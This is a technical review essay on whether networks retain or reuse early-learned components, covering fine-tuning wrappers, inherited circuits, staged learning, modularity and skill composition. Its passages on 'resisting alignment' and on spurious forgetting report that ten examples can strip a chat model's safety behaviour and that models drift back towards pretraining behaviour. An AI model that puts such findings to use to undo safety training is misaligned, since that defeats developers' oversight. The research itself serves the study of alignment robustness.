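A language model's training objective usually changes. Pretraining teaches the model to predict ordinary text, and fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller dataset, often with a much lower learning rate, to answer questions, do arithmetic or refuse harmful requests.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this change in models small enough to inspect. In one experiment, they pretrained a transformer on several tasks, including counting how often the letter a, b or c occurred in a string. In the most uneven version, 99.9% of the counting examples were for a and 0.1% were for b. They then fine-tuned the model only on counting b, using strings where b occurred exactly once more than a. The model could either learn to count b properly or keep counting a and add one.

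The fine-tuned model seems to have kept its old ability to count a's and added a step on top of it. It computes g(f(x)), where f is the old counter and g(n) = n + 1. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activations. The researchers chose the neurons for their effect on the old task, so the search itself might have built a counter, which is also a worry when training a mask to find a bigram predictor. That is unlikely here because they removed so few neurons.

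The old counter was still useful for the new task here, but in another experiment the earlier behaviour was less useful in later training. Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write simple children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. The first model used one in 56% of stories after 30 steps and 69% after 300, compared with 31% and 44% for the control. By step 3,000, the control was slightly ahead. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories.

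How much survived also depended on the learning rate. With a rate ten times higher during fine-tuning, the probe for the old count became less accurate in the most uneven version. The researchers had written a counting program directly into the weights of some models. In those models, a low rate left the attention on the letter the program counted, and a higher rate could redirect it only when the added-one shortcut was unavailable. Fine-tuning may produce a wrapper partly because it takes small steps and the nearest solution is a small addition to an existing computation.

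### A circuit that stayed in the same heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues located a retained component in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). The model read what was in each of seven labelled boxes and then had to name the object in one of them. They found 72 attention heads that carry out this task. Some heads find where the queried box appeared in the text, others pass that position to the end of the text, and a last group uses it to look up the object.

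They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model by replacing each of the other heads' outputs with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

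Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. Training on arithmetic made the model better at the box task, although the two are unrelated. In the arithmetic-trained models, the old circuit alone was more accurate than all of Llama-7B had been. Copying the circuit's activations from a fine-tuned model into the original model also improved the original, mainly by giving it better information about positions.

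This is stronger evidence of inheritance than the bigram subnetworks gave, because usefulness alone can't explain which heads the circuit occupies. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves a transformer's function unchanged. Learning about boxes from scratch would therefore not favour the same 72 positions as in Llama-7B, and the fine-tuned models use them because pretraining put the circuit there.

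The circuit is inherited, but it isn't clearly simple. Its 72 heads work together with all of the model's feed-forward layers, and Prakash and colleagues measured its accuracy but not its complexity. When they searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one, so the component had grown. The original circuit was also the model's best solution at the end of pretraining, and no better one had yet replaced it, so this case differs from that of a crude early rule surviving beside a refined one.

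### The pull back towards pretraining

If fine-tuning only adds to what pretraining built, it should be easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it is, because of the quantity of data. Alignment here means fine-tuning a model to behave as its developers intend.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a method of compression. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a lower loss compresses its text better. They consider a model trained on a large dataset (pretraining), a much smaller one (alignment) and a still smaller one (the disturbance). Under certain assumptions about how the data is distributed, enlarging the disturbance worsens compression of the alignment data faster than that of the pretraining data, by a factor of the same order as the ratio of their sizes. If there is 10,000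 times as much pretraining data, compression of the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times faster. They compare this to a stiff and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one further.

They tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though one gap was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions use different texts, and earlier checkpoints may produce more predictable text.

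In the second test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but became negative faster and ended up less positive. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. Tests with safe and unsafe answers gave similar results. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a stronger pull towards the original behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this account from whole datasets to individual training samples.

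The theorem, however, describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, so it doesn't depend on the order of training. Like the Bayesian learner with no memory, such a model would favour the large dataset even if it came last. The experiments do train models in stages, but they measure only the text the models write. Training on negative reviews could produce negative text without bringing back the computation used in pretraining. A model could therefore return to its earlier behaviour whether or not a component from pretraining had survived.

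### What a small update leaves open

More recent work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also finds that much of their ability was present before reasoning training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to reconstruct a reasoning model from its base model. The base model generates the text, while the reasoning model is used to decide when to apply each kind of reasoning step, using vectors for those steps taken from the base model. If the result performs like the reasoning model, then training mostly added rules for using existing mechanisms. The reconstruction's success differed strikingly between models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, so the two kinds of training seem to teach different things.

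Most of a language model's weights also seem to survive later reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this training changes only a small subnetwork, even though developers usually let it update every parameter, on the assumption that large changes in behaviour need large changes in the weights. Rounding may partly explain this, since in a common 16-bit format a weight of 0.02 stays exactly the same if training adds 0.00001 to it.

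A small update can leave either a simple or a complex old component unchanged, so the size of the update doesn't show whether the surviving component is simple. Suppose a network computes g·f(x), where g is a single weight and f has 10,000. If the new task calls for the opposite answers, training can change g from 1 to −1. This changes only one weight, whether f is a colour rule or a table of 10,000 memorised cases.

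An unchanged component may also be dormant. If the correct output on the new task is always zero, training can set g to 0 and leave f unchanged. The refined LLC of f would then be zero however complex f is, so a researcher would need to measure f's refined LLC at the earlier checkpoint.

### Forgetting that a little training reverses

Some old abilities seem to vanish during fine-tuning and then come back surprisingly easily. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient agent. Its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to destroy the effect of extensive safety training or to rebuild it.

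Quick relearning does not, however, prove that the old component was intact. Suppose a component's strength is y = u², where u is the value of two equal weights in successive layers, and training moves y towards 1 by gradient descent on ½(1 − y)². The strength then grows as

dy/dt = 2y(1 − y).

A component that starts at a strength of 0.001 takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.9, while one that starts at 0.1 takes 2.2. A component that had lost nine tenths of its strength would therefore recover in less than half the time it takes to grow from almost nothing. Other abilities can also speed recovery, because a model that has learned to read questions and answer in the right format has less to learn than a new one.

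In the most uneven version of the counting experiment, Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned model needed about 3,000 steps to count a perfectly again. A control model that had learned to count b instead of a in pretraining took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. The old ability to count a clearly helped, but it reduced the number of steps by only a third.

In a second, stricter test, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To check whether the old facts remained, they retrained the model on half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% when they retrained the checkpoint from step 150, and still 96% when they retrained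 the one from the end of training on the new people. One person's birthday can't be inferred from answers about another, so the tested facts must have been in the weights before retraining.

This retraining used questions about 50,000 people, so it was not particularly light. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the task. Much of the disruption seemed to come from changes in the lowest layers. Keeping those layers fixed raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, while other methods that used no old data reached at most 22%.

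In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a model first learned facts whose answers came from two separate groups, then new facts with answers from only one group. Recall of old facts with answers from the other group collapsed, partly recovered without retraining on them while the model went on learning new facts, and then slowly declined.

They attribute the collapse to the model representing questions such as "The hometown of … is" similarly, so an update that makes the new answers more likely for a new person does the same for everyone. Suppose the model's hometown scores for a person from the earlier training are 8 for Boston, 5 for Denver and 2 for Oslo, and only Oslo is among the new answers. If training adds 7 to the score of every new answer, Oslo rises to 9 and becomes the top answer. Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting the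 7 would restore Boston, the right answer, to the top.

The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the model's internal state to a fixed length before it produces an answer. If the shared shift has length s and the part specific to a fact has length σ, the specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the rescaled state, or 71% when the two are equal and 32% when the shift is three times as long. At first, shrinking the specific part helps with the new facts, because that part still points to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the facts individually, the specific part points to the right answers, and shrinking it hurts. Training then reduces the shift, which also brings back the old facts. In a small model without normalization, the old facts never came back.

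Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked the old ones. When the new facts were random details about invented people, the old facts disappeared and then returned. When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, the old facts stayed hidden, perhaps because the kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is better evidence than relearning that the old facts survived, because finding that direction requires only the weights before and after fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues note that they studied only one pretrained model and that the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways.

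In this case, the network retained old material that the new training did not require. That material was a large collection of memorised facts, very different from a simple subroutine. It survived because the early updates moved all the old facts together and preserved the differences between them. Later updates changed individual facts, and those losses accumulated for as long as training continued.

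## Building later skills from earlier ones

Even if an early solution does not survive as a separate part, it can affect what the network learns next. Gradient training can add new computation to what is already there, and some later skills hardly form without an earlier one to build on.

### One pattern after another

The simplest example is a linear network with two layers. Suppose the data contain two independent patterns, or modes, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and that their correct strengths are 4 and 1. The network's strength u for each mode is the product of two weights, one per layer, and the loss is

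½(4 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)².

If the two weights of a mode start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps changes its strength at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where s is the correct strength. While u is small, the rate is close to 2su, so both modes grow exponentially, and the stronger one grows four times as fast. If both start at 0.001, their strengths develop like this:

| Time | Strong mode (target 4) | Weak mode (target 1) |
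|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

The strong mode is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. The ratio of these times gets closer to 4 as the starting strengths get smaller. Between the two times, the loss stays near 0.5 for a while, which would look like a phase on a training curve.

The strong mode doesn't change while the network learns the weak one, because its gradient depends only on its own error, which has already reached zero. The final network is therefore the early solution plus an addition. This holds only if the modes are independent. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + x₂, each input has its own pair of weights, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. While the strength of x₂ is near zero, the best strength for x₁ is 4.5, because x₁ partly predicts x₂. As the network learns x₂, the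 strength of x₁ falls back to 4. The early solution remains, but later learning corrects it, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomial example.

The order also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, an optimiser for large models, is based on a method that moves the weights equally far along every direction with a gradient, however small. Under that method, the weak mode would finish first, because its weights only have to reach 1, while the strong mode's have to reach 2. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) finds that Muon learns features in parallel when every step uses all the training data, but that the noise from small batches restores one-at-a-time learning. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, the average step is again roughly proportional to the gradient.

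### A narrower network inside a wider one

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to layers made of interchangeable units (hidden neurons, image filters or attention heads). In the paper, a solution is simple if the architecture can express it with few units.

The first result is that a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. Suppose a network with one unit, with input weights u and output weights v, has trained until its gradient is zero. Now build a network with two units that both have input weights u, and give them output weights of 0.3v and 0.7v. This network computes the same function. The gradient for each unit's output weights is the same as in the narrow network, and the gradient for its input weights is 0.3 or 0.7 times as large, so all of these are zero too. The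 wide network is stuck at the narrow network's solution, although it could do better with two different units. Giving the second unit zero weights has the same effect in many architectures. Such a point is usually a saddle, where the loss is flat at first but falls in some direction further out.

The second result concerns the paths between saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical during training unless a disturbance separates them. A network of 100 units in two groups, with identical weights within each group, therefore behaves like a network of two units. If a small disturbance near a saddle splits just one group in two, the network moves towards the saddle of a network with one more unit.

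In linear networks, groups separate one at a time because the modes have different strengths, as in the example above. In simplified attention layers, they do so because the heads start with slightly different weights and the largest grows disproportionately fast. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). A head that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when one that started at 0.008 has only reached about 0.04.

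Simulations confirm the difference. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in simplified attention, because the largest starting values were then closer together, but widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau after the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in attention.

The two mechanisms also leave the early solution in different places. In a linear network, it is spread across all the units, because they all align with the strongest mode, so removing one unit would weaken it only a little. In simplified attention, it is mostly in one head, and removing that head would destroy it. Ablating single units could therefore find an early component in one network and miss it in another, even though both learned in stages. The theory doesn't guarantee that the first head's weights stay the same while later heads grow.

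The account fails in three situations. Networks with units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, also begin by lining up their weights, because tanh is nearly a straight line around zero. But lined-up tanh units do not act as a single unit once their weights grow, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle. Large random starting weights put a network far from all the paths between saddles, and its loss then usually falls smoothly. A linear network with a single output needs only one unit, so it has no intermediate solutions.

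The results about embedded solutions still hold for deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for two layers. Their simulations show similar stages in many deeper networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study the first escape from zero in deep networks whose units pass on only positive values. They prove that, along the best escape direction, the strongest mode of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in the 16th layer. This result covers only the start of training, and later stages remain open.

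### Learning a product one factor at a time

In a linear network, the strong mode does nothing to help the network learn the weak one. The staircase functions in Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, show a case where the earlier solution does help. Each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network has to learn either

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ or x₁x₂x₃ alone.

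The second function is harder to learn, even though it has only one term, because x₁x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with each single input and with the product of any two. For any given values of x₁ and x₂, the answer is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network that starts with small weights therefore gets almost no gradient towards the right inputs. For example, if the contribution of x₁x₂x₃ to the output is proportional to the product of three weights, and each weight is 0.1, that contribution is only about 0.001.

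With the staircase, the network can begin with x₁, which is correlated with the target. Once it has x₁, a unit that squares a sum can produce the next term, because

(x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂.

The product x₁x₂ is also correlated with the target, so training strengthens it. The network can then combine x₁x₂ with x₃ in the same way. Because x₁x₂ already has its full size, a single weight of 0.1 on x₃ gives the three-way product a size of about 0.1, a hundred times its earlier size.

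There are about 30 million ways to choose the ten inputs that form a product from a set of 30, but a search that adds one input at a time has only 255 candidates to check (30 for the first input, 29 for the second and so on). Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on the ten-step staircase and on the ten-way product alone, both with 30 inputs. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order from shortest to longest, but made no real progress on the product alone.

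To cover functions with missing steps, *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* introduces a measure called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs the network must learn to use at once. With d inputs, it conjectures a training time of about d^max(leap, 2), ignoring logarithmic factors. The leap is 1 for the staircase, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. With 30 inputs, d^max(leap, 2) is 900 for the first two functions and 27,000 for the third. The conjecture has been proved only for certain functions, in two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD.

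These results don't settle whether the network keeps x₁ as a separate part. In the main theorem of Abbe and colleagues, training proceeds one layer at a time and doesn't change finished layers, so later features have to build on the earlier ones. Their experiment with ordinary SGD tracked only which terms appeared in the output, so the network could have built x₁x₂ from its feature for x₁ and later rebuilt the longer terms some other way. Ablating the feature for x₁ at the end of training would help settle this, because every term should fail if the network still builds them all from that feature.

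### Looking for modules with masks

Earlier research on modules studied finished networks rather than the order in which they had learned things. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by training masks over frozen networks, much as Chang and Bergen later did to find bigram subnetworks. They trained a separate mask for each part of the task by learning the probability of keeping each weight, and the weights that the mask kept were the module for that part. Inverting the mask removes the module and shows what the rest of the network can do.

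A modular network should use different weights for different operations and the same weights whenever it repeats an operation. Csordás and colleagues found that their networks used different weights for different operations but did not reuse weights when an operation was repeated. In one test, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Addition and multiplication mostly used separate weights in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many as addition.

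One test of reuse trained networks to compute a + b and c + d modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. The networks learned a separate adder for each pair, although sharing one would have been most economical. A feedforward network left with only the weights for the first pair was always right on that pair but right only 1% of the time on the second, which is chance. With those weights removed instead, its accuracy was 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second. A recurrent network separated the sums more cleanly, with accuracies of 2% and 100% after the same removal. Both networks could have shared an adder, since the feedforward network received one pair at a time and the recurrent network could process the pairs in turn.

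A second experiment used images of digits with shuffled pixels. Each new task shuffled the pixels differently, so retraining only the first layer would have been enough to undo the shuffle and reuse the later layers. The networks shared few weights between tasks until they ran out of free ones. When the researchers gave old weights a much higher starting probability of inclusion than free ones, the tasks did share weights in the later layers.

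Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and send the answers to different places, but the weights that do this also tend to change how the numbers are represented. Learning addition again may be easier. If so, an early solution could stay intact while the network builds a second copy for a new use.

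*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether networks split a single task into smaller steps. The networks saw four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule, such as that one shape must be both inside and touching another. The researchers trained a mask to select weights that detect only whether one shape is inside the other. They then tested the selected weights alone on images that broke only the "inside" half of the rule and on images that broke only the "touching" half. If the network computes the two halves separately, the selected weights should do well only on the first kind of image, and removing them from the network should mainly hurt its performance on that kind.

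Image classifiers often showed this pattern, as did a small version of the language model BERT on rules about grammar. In some networks, each half of the rule had its own weights, but in others the result was mixed. When a rule combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, one type of classifier seemed to handle touching in a small module, but counting was more spread out. Lepori and colleagues also ran the procedure on untrained networks, to control for any structure the mask itself might create. Three of the results, including the one for counting, did not differ significantly from those of an untrained network.

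These findings are compatible with the duplicated adder. Lepori and colleagues note that the earlier study tested whether modules for some examples worked on others, but did not search for a specific step such as "repeat" in a command like "jump twice". A network can give each step its own weights without reusing them elsewhere. They also found that language models starting from pretrained weights developed separate modules more reliably than those trained from scratch, but pretraining did not have this effect in image models.

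Neither study trained the network on one step before the other, yet modules still formed, so a clean module in a finished network is no evidence that the network inherited it. Later experiments that tracked networks through training give stronger evidence of reuse across stages. Singh and colleagues, who swapped layers between checkpoints, studied a network that kept using its second layer when its strategy changed. Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned models added a new step on top of an old counter. In both cases, the later computation needed the old part's output in much the same form and place, so it required little new routing.

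### Whether reinforcement learning combines known skills

Developers often apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already learned many skills, which raises the same question at a larger scale. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define a skill as working out the output of a function applied to a string of characters. They first taught a model the separate functions, so that any new ability would have to come from combining them. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve unseen combinations of two functions, as well as combinations of more than two, which the training had left out. This ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced none of these results, which suggests that seeing the examples was not enough.

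Longer chains are a limited test of composition, since a model could succeed by repeating one procedure more often. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length from structure with the puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 4, 3, 2 and 2 to reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles of three and four numbers. The usual way of generating puzzles favours some structures, because a sum of four numbers can arise in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. They therefore chose the structure first and then the numbers.

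With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved between 68% and 75% of five-number puzzles at least once, and between 41% and 45% of six-number puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model soon produced most five-number structures at least once, but took far longer to use them correctly and reliably.

To test structure separately from length, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle of the form A/B + C from training, along with all its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use these structures, first with three numbers and then with four. As a control, they examined the original model, which could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the right puzzle. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly taught the model when to use a form it could already write.

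The structure of the answer also affected difficulty. When the smallest model answered a four-number puzzle by dividing two of the numbers by the other two, it was right 88% of the time. This fell to 77% for three numbers divided by one and 61% for one divided by three. Park and colleagues suggest that the last form is hard because the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the complicated part that follows. Supervised training on worked answers produced a different order of difficulty, so the puzzles alone do not explain the order.

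Other studies are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, with the two skills in each pair trained separately. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of three to five calculations. Reinforcement learning on these chains helped only if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Models that could do the individual calculations but had not been trained on combinations of them did not improve. The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

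The disagreement may come partly from the tasks the models were trained on. *OMEGA* trained models on isolated skills, with no reward for combining them. Training on combinations seems to help more. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems also got better at chains of three. Accuracy was 69%, compared with 40% under ordinary reinforcement learning, for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78% compared with 58% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks.

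This doesn't explain the result in *Select and Improve*, where the models did practise combinations. They may have succeeded too rarely to learn from this practice. If a model solves a chain once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, 99% of problems produce no correct answer to reinforce. Training on a few worked chains could raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

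All these results measure answers, so they don't show whether a model applies g to f(x) with the same weights it used for g alone. A language model might do so when it writes out f(x) as an intermediate step, because this puts f(x) back into its input in the form it has already learned to apply g to. The model then doesn't have to learn the internal routing that Csordás and colleagues found difficult, and it can use the same weights for g in both cases. One could check this by finding the components that compute g on its own and ablating them while the model works on g(f(x)). If the model has built a second copy of g, it should still get the combination right.

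### What reuse should cost

The local learning coefficient (LLC) quantifies the advantage of reuse. If A(u) is the loss of an adder with weights u, and the network uses the same adder for both sums, the total loss is A(u) + A(u) = 2A(u). Doubling the loss leaves the LLC unchanged, so using the adder a second time does not by itself increase the LLC. With two separate adders, the total loss is A(u) + A(v), and the LLC is the sum of the two adders' LLCs.

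Suppose an adder has an LLC of 20 and the routing needed to share it has an LLC of 8. The shared solution then has a total LLC of 28, compared with 40 for the duplicated one. With 10,000 examples, the free energy of the shared solution is lower by 12 × log 10,000, or about 110, so a Bayesian learner would almost certainly share the adder. If the routing had an LLC above 20, the learner would duplicate the adder instead. The adders could therefore be duplicated either because routing is that complex for these networks, or because gradient descent finds a second adder more easily than it finds the routing. Csordás and colleagues counted weights and measured accuracy, which can't distinguish these explanations.

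A similar calculation applies to an old branch that handles only easy inputs. Suppose a network has a general solution with an LLC of 40 that could handle every input, and an old branch with an LLC of 5 that still handles the easy ones, for a total of 45. If the network stopped using the branch, the branch's weights could vary without affecting the loss, and the total would fall to about 40, plus a little for whatever keeps the branch switched off. The free energy formula thus favours disconnecting a redundant branch. It doesn't favour erasing the disconnected weights, but weight decay would erase them.

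The branch is worth keeping only if it removes more complexity from the rest of the network than it adds. The line-1 shortcut that Wu and colleagues found may be such a branch, since the general mechanism did not seem to handle the shortcut's cases.

There is some evidence that the complexity of a whole network rises as its performance improves. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a gridworld. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it was equally likely to be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, its regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply. This agrees with the prediction that simple policies come first. But, as with the bigram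 predictor, an estimate for the whole network can't show whether the old part was reused, duplicated or replaced.

None of these studies compares the LLC of a reused component with that of a duplicated one. The double-addition task would be a good place to start, because the duplication is clear. One could set a network's weights by hand so that both pairs of numbers pass through one adder, train it briefly to make sure it is at a minimum, and estimate its LLC and that of a normally trained network of the same shape. If the hand-built network had the lower LLC, complexity could not explain why ordinary training produces two adders, and the cause would have to be the path that gradient descent takes.
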